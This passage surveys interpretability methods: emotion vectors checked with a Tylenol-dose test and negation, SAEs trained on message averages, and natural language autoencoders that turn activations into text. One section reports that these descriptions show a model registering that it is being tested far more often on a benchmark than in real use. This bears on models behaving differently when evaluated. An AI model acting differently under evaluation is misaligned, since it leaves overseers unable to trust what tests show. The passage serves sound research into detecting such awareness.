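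They then tested the resulting vectors on 12 situations that didn't name the emotion. In one, a user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice, which should activate "desperate". The vectors generally matched the intended emotions. The match could still partly reflect associated words, since "eviction" probably appears in many stories about desperation.

A second test largely rules out that possibility. A user writes that they feel great because a dose of the painkiller Tylenol has stopped their pain, and asks for help getting more. Two versions of the message differ only in the dose, which is either 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. In later layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active for the larger dose, although the user sounded equally cheerful in both versions. Early layers showed no clear difference.

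Negation gave a similar result. In early layers, the vector for an emotion was active at the emotion word whether users said they felt the emotion or said they didn't. By the late layers, its activity had dropped to nearly zero when they said they didn't. A researcher who reads an early layer could therefore mistake a detector of emotion words for a detector of emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues also report a probe that worked on artificial dialogues but failed on natural text. They wanted it to detect a character's underlying emotion even when the character hid it or talked about something else. On new examples from the same set of artificial dialogues, the probe identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of cases, compared with the 7% expected from guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of natural text, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content.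 The probe had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

The successful vectors also affected behaviour. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and strengthening the "hostile" vector made it less likely. These tests support the idea that the representation follows the situation, but the examples are in English, so they don't show whether the same vectors would work in other languages.

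### Reading more than one word at a time

Many SAE features respond to grammar or particular words, so they are awkward to use for auditing long conversations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this by averaging activations over a whole message before training the SAE. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. Features from an ordinary SAE mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature from the SAE trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

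A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a message 77% of the time. But it picked the right message out of ten only 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary features, which often contained specific words from the text. Features less tied to particular words might be more stable under paraphrase, but these comparisons don't test that.

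Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of features with a written description. One language model turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and another tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right],$$

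where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the recovered activation. The recovered activations explain 60–80% of the variance in the originals. The loss doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and some contain invented details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for instance, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether descriptions that mention being tested appeared where one would expect. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, these descriptions appeared on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark but in less than 1% of real conversations with Claude. When the researchers rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, the descriptions became less common.

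Both results would arise whether the method detects a belief about being tested or the surface features of a test, because making a scenario more realistic changes those features too.

In another of their cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one message that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude replied in Russian. It still did so when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the Russian reply didn't depend on that word. They eventually found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language.
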